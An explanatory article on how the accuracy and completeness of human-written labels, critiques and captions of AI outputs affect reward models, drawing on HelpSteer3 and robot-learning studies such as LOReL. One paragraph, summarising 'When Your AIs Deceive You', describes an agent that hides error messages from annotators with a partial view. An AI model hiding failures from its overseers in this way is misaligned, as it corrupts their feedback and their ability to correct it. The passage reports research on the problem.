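# The reliability of human-written descriptions of AI outputs as training signals for ranking and reward

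## What people write about AI outputs and how it becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of the systems' outputs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences between outputs and use them to train a reward model, which scores outputs. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. The method suits qualities that people recognise more easily than they can specify, such as tone or usefulness. It became widely known through ChatGPT.

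People take no part after the second step, so every later stage of training relies on the record of what they thought, which may be a click, a number, or a few sentences. A description is anything a person records about a model's output, and an annotator is the person who records it, usually for pay. An error in these descriptions can end up in the finished system without anyone intending it.

### Seven descriptions of one pair of answers

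The annotator guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, an open data set from NVIDIA (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), include an example in which a user asks who won Euro 2024, the European football championship. Response 1 correctly names Spain but wrongly puts the final on 13 July in Munich. Response 2 wrongly names England but gives the correct date and place, 14 July in Berlin. The guidelines rank Response 1 higher, even though it contains two mistakes and Response 2 only one, because the user wanted to know the winner.

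An annotator faced with this pair might record any of the following.

| Kind of description | Example |
|---|---|
| Preference label | Response 1 is better than Response 2. |
| Attribute rating | Correctness: 3 out of 5 for Response 1, 2 out of 5 for Response 2. |
| Justification | Response 1 is better than Response 2. It names the team that won, which is what the user asked, although its date is wrong. |
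| Critique | Response 1 correctly names Spain but puts the final a day too early. |
| Marked error | "13 July" highlighted in Response 1, "England" highlighted in Response 2. |
| Caption | Names a winner of Euro 2024, with a date and a city. (The same for both.) |
| Summary | Response 1 credits Spain and Response 2 credits England. |

A justification defends a choice between two outputs. A critique names particular strengths or flaws and can address a single output. Models write critiques too. Captions and summaries add little to answers this short, but they are useful for images, video and long transcripts, where someone can read the description instead of inspecting the output.

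### How HelpSteer3-Preference was made

The data set has 40,476 items, each consisting of a conversation and two candidate answers to its last turn from two different models out of a set of 17. Three to five people judged each item independently. The more than 6,400 annotators came from 77 countries and regions and worked for the contractors Scale AI and Translated. They needed a relevant degree for science and mathematics items, work experience in software engineering for code items, and fluency in the language for multilingual items. The requirements for general questions were the lowest.

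An annotator first checks whether to skip the item, for example because it asks for medical advice or needs knowledge from after July 2024. The annotator then scores each response from 1 to 5 for correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity and overall helpfulness, and ticks boxes such as "Key information is missing". The annotator also writes 50 to 250 words on how helpful each response is, without mentioning the other response.

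Annotators choose from seven options. They can rate either response as slightly better, better or much better than the other, or declare neither valid. There is no option for a tie. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) explain in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the predecessor of this data set, that they left it out to discourage noncommittal answers and make annotators look harder at small differences. Under the HelpSteer3 guidelines, annotators should slightly prefer the shorter answer when two responses are tied. Some "slightly better" labels must therefore reflect this length rule, and they look the same as labels that reflect a perceived difference in quality.

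Annotators finish by writing a justification of 10 to 50 words. It must open with a set sentence stating which response is better and by how much, and it may not contain lists, vague statements or first-person phrases such as "I think that". Without the first person, a matter of taste reads like a fact about the responses. The word limit also keeps justifications short. Wang and colleagues report a mean length of 215 characters, compared with 483 in HelpSteer2-Preference, whose guidelines set no such limit.

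Annotators could search the web to check facts, but the project forbade them to use language-model tools, and both contractors took steps to enforce this. The researchers wanted to avoid a problem with some earlier data sets, which took their labels from GPT-4. Such labels can be no more accurate than GPT-4 itself, and they reflect its tendency to favour answers that resemble its own. After collecting the annotations, the researchers dropped outliers and averaged the rest into one overall preference per item.

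### From label to score

The most common kind of reward model starts out as a language model. Developers replace the part that predicts the next word with a layer that converts the model's final internal state into a single number, the reward $r$ (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, 2026). They train the model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, labeled to show which answer was preferred. These labels usually come from human annotators and carefully prompted language models (*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, 2026).

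The link between label and number is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It sets the probability that an annotator prefers one answer to another at $\sigma(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected}))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training then minimises

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(\text{chosen}) - r(\text{rejected})\big).$$

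Suppose an untrained reward model scores the football pair at 0.2 for Response 1 (Spain) and 0.7 for Response 2 (England). The annotator chose Response 1, so the gap between the chosen and rejected scores is −0.5. The model therefore gives the annotator's choice a probability of $\sigma(-0.5) \approx 0.38$, and the loss is about 0.97. The gradient raises the chosen score and lowers the rejected one, with a magnitude of $1 - 0.38 = 0.62$ for each. With a step size of 0.5, both scores move by 0.31, which brings Response 1 up to 0.51 and Response 2 down to 0.39. The gap is now +0.12, the probability 0.53 and the loss 0.63. (Real training changes the network's weights rather than the two scores directly, so the scores don't move by exactly these amounts, and the scores of other answers change too.) If the model had already scored Spain three points higher, the gradient's magnitude would have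 been only about 0.05, so most of the training signal comes from pairs on which the model and the label disagree.

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two answers' scores. Adding ten to every score changes nothing, so a single score has no meaning by itself. The best Bradley-Terry model in *HelpSteer2-Preference* produced scores between −33.50 and 2.65 on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models pick the better of two answers. A score of −5 from that model can only be judged against the scores of other answers to the same prompt.

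The plain loss also ignores how strongly the annotator felt, so "much better" and "slightly better" train the model identically. HelpSteer2 multiplied the loss by the strength of the preference, from 1 to 3, and accuracy on RewardBench rose from 91.5 to 92.7 per cent. This modest gain came from information the annotators had already supplied.

A regression reward model reads one answer and learns to predict the rating that annotators gave it. Training minimises the squared error, so if they rated helpfulness at 3 and the model predicts 2.2, the loss is 0.64. Its scores keep the meaning of the original scale, so a developer can discard every answer below a fixed threshold, which Bradley-Terry scores do not allow. On matched data, Wang and colleagues found that the two methods performed almost equally, with 93.0 for regression on helpfulness alone and 92.7 for the strength-weighted Bradley-Terry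 model. A Bradley-Terry model that started from the regression model reached 93.7. Ratings and preferences evidently hold somewhat different information, since annotators still consistently preferred one answer in 45.5 per cent of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings.

A generative reward model writes a critique of the answers before it gives its verdict. In the version from *HelpSteer3-Preference*, the verdict is a helpfulness score for each answer and a ranking, and the reward falls by one for every point by which these differ from the annotators'. If both scores and the ranking are each off by one, the reward is −3. A verdict in the wrong format lowers the reward by 100. This is an outcome reward, which depends on agreement with the annotators and not on what the critique said. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, see a weakness in this when the choice is between two answers.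 A random guess is right half the time, and when it is, training reinforces whatever critique came before it.

In 2025 Wang and colleagues estimated that a single judgement from a generative reward model takes more than 100 times as much compute as one from a Bradley-Terry model, and considered this a serious obstacle to using generative reward models in RLHF. NVIDIA's own model builders have since used them in RLHF. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) they trained one on HelpSteer3 and other preference data, citing evidence that such models generalise better than Bradley-Terry models and are harder for the language model to exploit. RLHF needs a reward for every sampled answer, so a model that compares answers in pairs needs a way to turn those comparisons into individual rewards. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) compared all the answers sampled for a prompt with one another, which would take 120 comparisons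 for 16 answers. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compared each answer with one fixed answer from another company's model, and penalised long reasoning in the reward model to save time. The HelpSteer3 annotators' work therefore reaches released systems through critiques written by a machine.

Best-of-N selection uses a reward model without training the language model further. For each prompt, the developer generates N answers, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. With N = 2 and the scores from the worked step above, the developer keeps the Spain answer, which scored 0.51 against 0.39 for the other. RLHF instead uses the reward to update the language model's weights.

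### Input, target, standard

The annotator's justification and critique in the table both mention the wrong date, but neither mentions Munich. How much this omission matters depends on how the description is used.

A ranker, meaning any model or rule that orders outputs by quality, can take descriptions as input instead of the outputs themselves. A system might order videos by their captions, or a team with thousands of long transcripts might have a model rank summaries of them. The ranker then has only the information in the descriptions. This annotator's critique gives it no information about Munich, however capable it is. The captions are even less useful because both answers have the same one, so the ranker has no basis for ordering them.

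A model that learns to predict the description is also given the output. All the reward models above use labels or ratings as targets in this way. The oversight about Munich doesn't change the preference label, since the winner settles the comparison, but it may well have inflated the correctness rating. The target can also be text. Wang and colleagues trained a "Pairwise Justifier" on HelpSteer2-Preference to read both answers and reproduce the annotator's justification followed by the verdict. It was less accurate than models trained on labels or ratings. Enough justifications that overlook wrong cities will teach such a model to overlook them too.

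The remaining job is to serve as a standard against which someone checks a model's own critique. This makes a process reward possible, meaning credit for the quality of the critique and not just for the verdict. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) takes the direct route and rewards a critique for its similarity to the human one. Li and colleagues break the comparison into parts. An outside language model turns human critiques into lists of keypoints, and a second model learns from these lists to write keypoints for pairs that no human has critiqued. A verifier then marks each keypoint as matched, missing or incorrect in the critique under test. With $m$ matched, $u$ missing and $e$ incorrect, the score is

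$$q = \frac{2m}{2m + u + 2e}.$$

Suppose the annotator's remarks yield three keypoints: Spain is the right winner, the date in Response 1 is wrong, and England is the wrong winner. A model's critique gets both teams right, doesn't mention the date, and correctly points out that the final was not in Munich. It scores 0.8. It would score the same without the remark about Munich, because no keypoint covers the city.

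A false statement by the annotator does more harm than an omission. Suppose the annotator had written that the date was right, and the verifier accepted that keypoint. A model's critique that correctly called the date wrong would then have two matches and one incorrect point, for a score of 0.67. It would have scored 0.8 if it hadn't mentioned the date. Whatever the annotator writes, a critique earns process credit only if its verdict agrees with the preference label, so when the label is wrong, an accurate critique with the right verdict earns nothing.

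## What it means for a description to be faithful

The critique of Response 1 in the football example makes two true statements, one about the winner and one about the date, but leaves out the wrong city. A faithful description has to meet two conditions. Its statements must be true of the output, and it must leave out nothing that matters to the judgement. Both conditions come in degrees:

$$\text{truth}=\frac{\text{true statements}}{\text{all statements in the description}}\qquad \text{coverage}=\frac{\text{relevant features mentioned}}{\text{all relevant features of the output}}$$

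If the relevant features of Response 1 are the winner, date and city it gives for the final, the critique scores 2/2 for truth and 2/3 for coverage. Adding "and it wrongly puts the final in Munich" would raise coverage to 3/3. Adding "and it is written in German" would instead lower truth to 2/3 and leave coverage at 2/3.

Researchers who evaluate image captions use the same two measures, often calling them precision and recall. *VALOR-EVAL* (2024), a benchmark for image descriptions, has a coverage score much like the one above but uses "faithfulness" to mean only truth. A caption that accurately describes just one corner of the picture can therefore get a perfect faithfulness score.

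Precision and recall are easy to confuse in practice. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) discusses an automatic judge that checks whether a caption mentions a given thing in a picture, such as a stain or an arch. A "no" means that the caption omitted the thing, not that it contains a false claim. Counting each "no" as a false claim would make long captions look the most truthful, because they mention more things. *CAPability* (2025), the benchmark that supplies the judge, separates the two measures by including omitted elements in the denominator of recall but not in that of precision. If a caption gets five of ten elements right, gets one wrong and skips four, its precision is 5/6 and its recall is 5/10.

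Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Critique of Critique*, applied both measures to critiques of language-model answers. They had GPT-4 split each critique into the smallest statements that make sense alone and check whether each was factual. GPT-4 then counted how many points from a reference critique also appeared in the critique under test. Critiques by human annotators scored 83.19 per cent for truth and 60.65 per cent for coverage. They averaged 3.31 statements, compared with 7.02 in the reference critiques.

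People's critiques were thus mostly true but noticeably incomplete. However, GPT-4 also wrote the reference critiques, so the coverage figure measures what share of GPT-4's points people mentioned. Postgraduate students rated those references 6.56 out of 7, which is some reassurance. For creative writing, Sun and colleagues doubt that anyone could collect a complete list of valid points, and without one, there is no clear total to measure coverage against.

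### Agreement, plausibility and honesty

If five annotators all overlook Munich, their critiques agree perfectly and share the same gap. Agreement between descriptions can be evidence that they are faithful, but faithfulness itself depends on how a description relates to the output. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* uses separate prompts to assess the two. One has a language model count how many points of a critique match the critiques that humans wrote, and the other has it read the conversation and both responses and judge whether the critique is accurate. A correct remark about Munich lowers a critique's precision under the matching prompt if no human made the same remark.

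Plausibility is how convincing a description is to people. "Response 1 names Spain and gives the correct date, 13 July" is false, but it is as convincing as the truth to anyone who doesn't check the date. A supervisor who reviews justifications without opening the outputs is therefore grading plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warned against confusing plausibility with faithfulness in research on explaining models' decisions. Their example is a judge who relies on a convincing but wrong explanation of why a model predicted that a defendant would reoffend. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) adds that the way developers train language models favours explanations that sound right over ones that reflect how the model reached its answer.

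Usefulness doesn't establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains a model's predictions by highlighting parts of the text. It highlights random content words when the prediction is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who use the system make better decisions because a sensible-looking explanation signals a correct prediction, even though no highlight reflects anything the model did. Annotators' comments could work the same way. If people wrote longer comments about better answers, a ranker that counted words would do well even if every comment were false.

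Faithfulness is harder to separate from honesty about one's own reasons, because a justification appears to describe both the output and the annotator's choice. Suppose an annotator picks the Spain answer because it came first on the screen, then writes that it names the right winner. The justification describes the output correctly but misstates the reason for the choice. If a ranker is meant to use information about the answers, only the justification's accuracy about the output matters. Choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has swapped their recorded choice for the option they rejected, is a reason to doubt justifications as accounts of choices, but it doesn't make their statements about outputs false.

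In research on explanations, "faithful" usually means true to the reasoning behind a decision. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses the word in this sense and regards its measurement as an open problem, since nobody can observe a model's decision process directly and the available proxies can disagree. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge this kind of faithfulness at all, because if they understood the model's reasoning, they wouldn't need the explanation. Their argument doesn't apply to descriptions of outputs, since anyone with enough time and knowledge can read the output and compare the description with it.

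### Hard cases

Suppose an annotator describes a short program that is meant to delete old backups. The description says that the program has clear variable names and helpful comments, handles an empty folder, and runs quickly. All of this is true, but the description omits that the program sorts the files in the wrong direction and deletes the newest backup.

If every feature counts equally, this description has a coverage of 4/5, which is far too high for a description that omits the bug. Each feature needs a weight that reflects how much it should affect the judgement. With a weight of 16 for the bug and 1 for each of the others, coverage falls to 4/20, or 0.2. But someone has to choose the weights, because the program doesn't determine them.

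The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen distinguished true descriptions from good ones in his 1980 essay "Description as Choice". According to Mukherjee and Mukherjee (2003), in *Metodología de la economía*, he held that truth is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good description. A description of wheat yields could mention the farmer's training, the soil, the season, the microorganisms that thrive in that season, and endlessly more, so what to include has to depend on the purpose. *Amartya Sen as a social and political theorist* (2023) notes that the describer has to choose categories as well as facts. Coverage therefore has no value until someone says what the description is for. The comments in the code hardly matter to a user who wants to keep their latest backup, but they might matter more than the bug to a teacher marking programming style.

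An example from caption scoring supports Sen's claim that truth isn't even necessary. *Transparent Human Evaluation for Image Captioning* (Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2021) scores captions from 1 to 5 on precision and recall, then averages the two. For a photograph of an otter with two frisbees, "there is something on something" gets 5 for precision and 1 for recall. "A dog on the beach with two pink and yellow frisbees" gets 3 and 5, because the scorers count the wrong animal only against precision. The false caption therefore averages 4 and the true one 3, and most people would probably prefer the false one. It would still cause errors in a ranker used to find otters. According to Mukherjee and Mukherjee, Sen himself warned that a description with no limit on falsehood could end up useless. It seems best to keep truth as a condition while accepting that a partly false description can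 be more useful than an incomplete one.

"Contains accurate information about the final" is true of both football answers, so it doesn't help a ranker choose between them. Under the scoring instructions in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026), a similarly generic critique, such as one that says only "The position does not justify its claims", should generally score zero. It may score higher if it picks out a particular claim in a long text, and much higher if it argues that the claim is false. In a comparison, the relevant features are those on which the outputs differ, so a statement that applies equally to both adds nothing to coverage.

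A specific description can also fit many outputs. "Names Spain as the winner in a single correct sentence" fits thousands of answers, which is harmless if they are all equally good. Kasai and colleagues suggest asking what image a caption leads the reader to imagine, and giving the caption a low recall score if it allows many images that differ substantially from the real one. For ranking, only differences in quality matter. The description of the backup program fails this test because it fits both a working program and the one that deletes the wrong file.

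*Toward Robust Hyper-Detailed Image Captioning* (2024) turns the idea into a measurement by testing whether questions about an image can be answered from its caption alone, as they should be if the caption captures everything. The benchmark has 19,899 multiple-choice questions, about 50 per image. A question like "Which backup does the program delete?" would have shown that the description omitted the bug, provided that somebody thought to ask it. GPT-4o wrote the benchmark's questions, so its choice of questions in effect determined which features counted as relevant.

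Finally, an annotator may prefer the Spain answer "because it gives the correct date". The preference label is right but the justification is false, so the annotation as a whole can't be called correct or incorrect. The error affects a model that learns to reproduce the justification, but not a reward model that trains only on the label. The label was also right by luck, because an annotator who looks at dates and ignores winners will get other pairs wrong.

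### What an omission costs a ranker

Suppose a ranker has to order two outputs, one flawed and one sound, using only a description of each. The annotator reports the flaw with probability $r$ when it is present and with probability $f$ when it is absent. If the annotator reports the flaw in only one output, the ranker puts the other first. Otherwise, it orders them at random.

Let $X$ be 1 if the description of the flawed output reports the flaw and 0 otherwise, and let $Y$ be the same for the sound output. The ranker is certain to be right when $X=1$ and $Y=0$, certain to be wrong when $X=0$ and $Y=1$, and right half the time when they are equal. The expression $(1+X-Y)/2$ gives the correct value in every case. Since $X$ averages $r$ and $Y$ averages $f$,

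$$P(\text{correct order})=\frac{1+r-f}{2}.$$

With $r=0.6$ and $f=0.05$, the ranker gets $(1+0.6-0.05)/2=0.775$ of such pairs right. If the two reports are independent, the cases break down as follows.

| Flaw reported for the flawed output | Flaw reported for the sound output | Probability | Chance of correct order | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.57 | 1 | 0.570 |
| No | Yes | 0.02 | 0 | 0.000 |
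| Yes | Yes | 0.03 | 0.5 | 0.015 |
| No | No | 0.38 | 0.5 | 0.190 |

(The formula itself doesn't need independence, because averages add up whether or not the reports are related.)

Perfect descriptions would give an accuracy of 1, so the ranker loses 0.225, of which 0.2 comes from omissions and only 0.025 from false reports. Removing every false report would raise accuracy to just 0.8. An $r$ of 0.6 happens to be close to the 60.65 per cent coverage that Sun and colleagues found for human critiques, but their figure is an average over all points, and people may well report serious flaws more often than minor ones.

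The largest loss comes from the 38 per cent of pairs in which neither description reports the flaw, and more training on the same descriptions cannot recover it. If the two descriptions are identical, as the captions of the football answers were, the ranker has to give both outputs the same score, whatever it has learned. It can do better than chance if the descriptions preserve some other difference that is related to the flaw. For instance, one description might mention untidy code, and untidy programs tend to have more bugs.

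A model that receives the outputs as well as the descriptions can rank programs correctly even when annotators miss some bugs. Suppose annotators describe 1,000 programs with the backup bug and 1,000 without it. At the rates above, they report the bug in about 600 of the flawed programs and 50 of the sound ones. The model can learn that annotators report the bug in 60 per cent of programs that sort in the wrong direction and 5 per cent of other programs. It can then rank every flawed program below every sound one, including the 400 whose bug nobody reported. This works only if the model can recognise the bug and annotators report it more often when it is present. If nobody ever notices the bug, flawed and sound programs receive the same reports, and the model cannot learn from them to rank one below the other.

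In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) mathematically model annotators who see only part of what an AI system did. In one example, an agent installs software and can hide error messages. A person who sees no error in the log doesn't know whether the agent left the system untouched or hid a failed installation, so they judge the log by its expected value across these possibilities.

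If both possibilities seem equally likely, values of 0 and −4 average −2, and so do values of −1 and −3. The person makes the same comparisons either way, so we can't tell from them which values the person holds. Lang and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons determine the values only up to a constant and a set of alternatives that they call the ambiguity. The ambiguity sometimes disappears, but in other cases it is large enough for the resulting system to perform arbitrarily badly by the person's real standards. In their small experiments, the learning method did better when it took the person's partial view into account, but this required knowing what the person believed about the hidden part, and developers rarely know that.

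### Whose standard the annotation should meet

Whether Spain won Euro 2024 doesn't depend on anyone's guidelines, but ranking a response with the right winner and the wrong city against one with the wrong winner and the right city requires a standard. So does choosing the weights in a measure of coverage. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that annotators can play, each with its own standard.

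Under *extension*, annotators stand in for the system's designers, who don't have time to judge every case. A good annotator answers as the designers would, and the designers can overrule any label they disagree with. Under *evidence*, annotators supply information that the designers lack, either about facts, such as a safe dose of a medicine, or about what a community believes or finds acceptable. Designers who ignore this evidence are irrational. Under *authority*, annotators have the right to decide. Coyne thinks they can have this right only as members of a random or representative group, and probably only if the company has agreed to be bound by their decisions.

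Suppose a user asks a chatbot to quote a line from a rap song. Response A quotes it in full, including a swear word, and Response B replaces the swear word with asterisks. An annotator prefers B because A is offensive. The designers accept verbatim quotation, but seven in ten people in the community would find A offensive. Under extension, the label is wrong and the designers should correct it. As evidence of what the community thinks, the label is right, and the 7–3 split is worth keeping because the community's division of opinion is what the labels are meant to measure. Under authority, the label is a vote, so comparing it with the designers' opinion or a survey can't show that it is wrong, though people can still ask whether the panel was representative.

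The choice of model also affects how developers should treat an annotator who often disagrees with them. Under extension, they can reasonably test annotators on examples the developers have labeled and remove those who diverge. If the aim is to learn what the community thinks, removing those annotators discards the information the developers were paying for.

One objection is that real annotation instructions mix all three models, so there may be no single standard for a label to meet. Coyne himself supplies much of the evidence. OpenAI's researchers wrote that InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, was aligned to their own preferences, and they screened annotators partly for agreement with the researchers. Yet they also asked applicants how well they could identify speech that is sensitive for different groups, which makes more sense if annotators are a source of evidence. They told annotators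 to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without saying by whose standard. Coyne calls the likely result fragmentation, in which some labels follow company policy, some an independent standard, and some the annotator's own decision. He suggests that this may partly explain why annotators so often disagree, but this is conjecture because his survey relies on published descriptions of the projects, not on experiments with annotators.

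Some mixtures are coherent. If designers simply want the facts, an annotator who follows the facts also follows the designers. Evidence and authority can also go together, as they do in a jury. People accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because of how courts select jurors. Coyne finds no way to combine authority with extension, because choosing annotators who agree with the designers removes the independence that the annotators' authority depends on.

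Coyne proposes splitting annotation into separate qualities and choosing a model for each, such as evidence for factual accuracy and extension for tone. Developers would still have to decide how much each quality counts when they conflict, and he accepts that this raises the same question of whose judgement should settle it. His proposal also doesn't help with labels that already exist. A HelpSteer3 label that follows the length rule for ties is correct by the designers' standard, but false if taken as evidence that the shorter answer is better. Two careful auditors could therefore report different error rates for the same labels because they applied different standards.

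## Captions and summaries that stand in for the output

Unlike a preference label, a caption can identify which task an output accomplished, so that developers can reward other outputs for accomplishing the same task. Robotics researchers use captions this way because it is hard to write a formula that recognises an open drawer in a camera image. If a caption is false or incomplete, the reward model learns a distorted version of the task.

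### How LOReL learns a reward from captions

*Learning Language-Conditioned Robot Behavior from Offline Data and Crowd-Sourced Annotation* (Nair, Mitchell and colleagues, 2021) introduced LOReL, an early system of this kind. The researchers started with 3,000 recorded episodes of a robot arm at a desk with two drawers, a cabinet and loose objects such as a stapler. The arm had been learning by trial and error, so in many episodes it accomplished nothing.

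Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, watched the videos and described each one as a command, such as "open the left drawer". The guidelines allowed only commands that the robot had successfully completed. If the robot tried to pick up a marker and narrowly failed, the worker was supposed to write something like "reach to the marker". The researchers collected two captions per episode, 6,000 in total, with 1,699 different wordings. They then dropped the episodes in which workers said that the robot did nothing or that they couldn't tell what it was doing, which left 1,600.

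The reward model is a classifier, $R(s_0, s, l)$. It takes an image from the start of an episode, a later image and a sentence, and estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, whether the change between the images completes the task described in the sentence. It trains on one kind of positive example and two kinds of negative example.

- For a positive example, the researchers pair an episode's own caption with an image from its first quarter and one from its last quarter.
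- For a borrowed negative, they pair the caption with images from an episode that has a different caption.
- For a reversed negative, they keep the episode and its caption but swap the first and last images, so that an opening drawer appears to close.

Training minimises the average of

$$-\log R(\text{positive})-\log\big(1-R(\text{negative})\big).$$

A score of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss if the example is labeled positive, but 2.30 if it is labeled negative. When a positive example is mislabeled as negative and the classifier scores it correctly, the label therefore produces a large correction in the wrong direction.

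To carry out a command, the robot also needs a model that predicts what the cameras will show after a given series of movements. This model learns from the recordings without captions. A planner samples 48 sequences of five movements, predicts the final image for each and scores it with the reward model. It samples again around the best sequences, and after three rounds the robot performs the highest-scoring one. The robot then plans the next five movements, up to a total of 30. The reward model acts as a ranker here, since the planner uses its scores only to choose the best predicted outcome.

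Nair and colleagues tested five commands, with ten trials each, and repeated the tests after removing parts of the method.

| Success rate (%) | Full method | No reversed negatives | No filtering of captions | First and last images only |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Open the left drawer | 90 | 30 | 70 | 30 |
| Open the right drawer | 40 | 0 | 20 | 30 |
| Move the stapler | 50 | 0 | 10 | 70 |
| Reach the marker | 70 | 70 | 0 | 10 |
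| Reach the cabinet | 80 | 80 | 30 | 20 |
| Average | 66 | 36 | 26 | 32 |

The column without filtering comes closest to measuring the effect of bad captions. According to Nair and colleagues, workers sometimes wrote "do nothing" when they were unsure, which made those captions especially unreliable. But the filter removed almost half the episodes, and they also suspect that so many "do nothing" examples crowded out more useful ones. The drop from 66 to 26 per cent therefore reflects both false captions and an unbalanced data set.

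### True captions, false negatives

Different captions often describe the same outcome, so a borrowed negative can be wrong. The most common captions in the filtered data were "open the left drawer", with 140 uses, and "open left drawer", with 101. LOReL's rule compares only the wording, so it can label an episode with the second caption as a failure to carry out the first. If all 1,600 episodes kept both captions, "open left drawer" made up 3.3 per cent of the 3,060 captions that differed from "open the left drawer".

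Omissions can do more damage. Suppose the left drawer opens in 100 of 1,000 episodes, and each episode has one caption. In 80 of those 100, the annotator writes "open the left drawer". In the other 20, the arm also pushes the stapler, and the annotator writes only "move the stapler", which is true but omits the drawer.

The borrowed negatives for "open the left drawer" come from the 920 episodes with other captions. Of these episodes, 20 show the drawer opening, so about 2.2 per cent of the negatives are false. If training uses equal numbers of positives and borrowed negatives, there are about 2.2 false negatives for every 100 positives. The loss is lowest when the score for each recognisable kind of change equals the share of its examples labelled positive. If the 20 episodes looked like the other 80, the classifier would give all drawer openings a score of $100/102.2\approx0.98$. This wouldn't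 affect the planner's choices, since the outcomes it should reject would still score lower.

But the stapler is visible in the classifier's images. Openings that also move the stapler appear only as negatives for this sentence, so the score with the lowest loss is 0. A robot that opened the drawer and nudged the stapler would score no higher than one that left the drawer shut. (A real network would probably give some credit because the images resemble other drawer openings.) Omissions that would be harmless at random are therefore serious when they depend on something visible in the images, even if there are no more of them.

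More complete captions can still produce false negatives. Nair and colleagues also tested LOReL in a simulator with a drawer, a faucet and two mugs, where a program wrote the captions from the objects' true positions. It listed every object that moved, in random order. An episode captioned "open drawer and turn faucet left" could therefore serve as a negative for "open drawer", and even for "turn faucet left and open drawer", without any human error.

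The borrowed negatives seem well worth including even though some are false. LOReL succeeded in 56 per cent of the simulated trials with them and 27 per cent without them.

Reversed negatives have a similar problem. If the robot pushes a stapler from left to right, the reversed images show it going from right to left, which also satisfies "move the stapler". In an episode of "open and close the drawer", the drawer looks much the same at the beginning and the end, so the classifier receives nearly identical pairs as positives and negatives and cannot distinguish the action from doing nothing. Nair and colleagues acknowledge that LOReL cannot learn tasks that depend on what happens along the way. Even so, without reversed negatives, success at "move the stapler" fell from five trials in ten to none, so their benefit probably outweighed the errors.

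Even when the classifier makes no mistakes, a reward learned from vague captions won't reliably favour the outcome a particular user has in mind. "Open the drawer" appears 55 times without specifying which drawer. "Move the stapler" can describe a slight nudge or a push across the desk, and in the robot trials any movement counted as success. "Reach to the marker" covers both a deliberate reach and a failed attempt to pick the marker up.

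### Other ways to choose negatives

The earlier *Reward Learning from Narrated Demonstrations* (Tung, Harley and Fragkiadaki, 2018) had people describe their own actions as they performed them. A demonstrator wearing a camera and microphone might say, "I am placing the cup on the opening of the bottle." The narrator knows what the action is meant to achieve, whereas LOReL's workers had to infer it from a recording of a robot that might have had no clear aim.

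The researchers took positives from the last frames of each demonstration and negatives from its first frames, before the objects were in place. Since the same objects appear in both, the reward model has to learn how their positions differ. No caption comes from another episode. A false negative can still occur if the caption was already true at the start, for example when someone moves an orange between two spots that are both to the left of a bowl.

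This reward model classified 92 per cent of test images correctly, while a version with randomly chosen negatives did no better than chance. However, the random negatives came from a collection of still photographs, so the two versions differed in where their negatives came from as well as how they were chosen.

Tung and colleagues then used a learned reward with 95 per cent accuracy to train policies, the programs that choose a robot's actions, to put objects into containers. A policy that received the objects' positions succeeded in 88 per cent of trials with familiar objects and 50 per cent with unfamiliar ones, compared with 96 and 78 per cent when it trained on the simulator's exact reward. A policy that worked from camera images succeeded in 71 per cent of trials with familiar objects under either reward, but with unfamiliar objects it did better with the learned reward, at 40 per cent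 compared with 27. A small error rate in the reward can evidently make a policy much less successful, but the effect depends on which policy learns from it.

Alakuijala, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Video-Language Critic*, scored 12 frames from across a video instead of two images. During training, their model compares each video with its own caption and with the captions of the other videos in the same batch. For a video $v_i$ with caption $c_i$, the loss is

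$$-\log\frac{e^{S(v_i,c_i)}}{\sum_j e^{S(v_i,c_j)}},$$

where $S$ is the model's score for how well a caption fits a video. The method also trains in the other direction, by comparing each caption with all the videos. A further term penalises any fall in the score as a successful video progresses.

The other captions in the batch are also borrowed negatives. If one of them is "open left drawer" and the video's own caption is "open the left drawer", an accurate model should score them equally. The formula then gives the video's own caption a share of at most one half, so the loss cannot fall below $\log 2\approx0.69$. To reduce it further, the model has to find a difference unrelated to the task, such as one laboratory's typical phrasing.

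Alakuijala and colleagues noticed that a model can also match many captions to videos by recognising the objects, without detecting whether the robot completed the task. They therefore chose their model's design using 19 test cases in which the robot grasped different objects from the same starting arrangement.

On six simulated tasks that the reward models had not seen in training, policies trained with Video-Language Critic averaged 72 per cent success, compared with 59 per cent for LOReL and 41 per cent for a reward given only on completion, with margins of error of around ten points. Alakuijala and colleagues also had each reward model pick the successful attempt out of six. Video-Language Critic was right 80 per cent of the time and LOReL 36 per cent. These results don't isolate the effect of false negatives, because the two models differ in many ways besides their negatives, including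 how much of the video they see.

### Captions in current robot training

Researchers now build robot reward models on vision-language models, which take both images and text and are already trained on large amounts of general data. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) adapted such models to rate a full episode's progress on a given task from 1 to 5. In their simulations, more accurate reward models led to better policies, with a correlation of 0.83.

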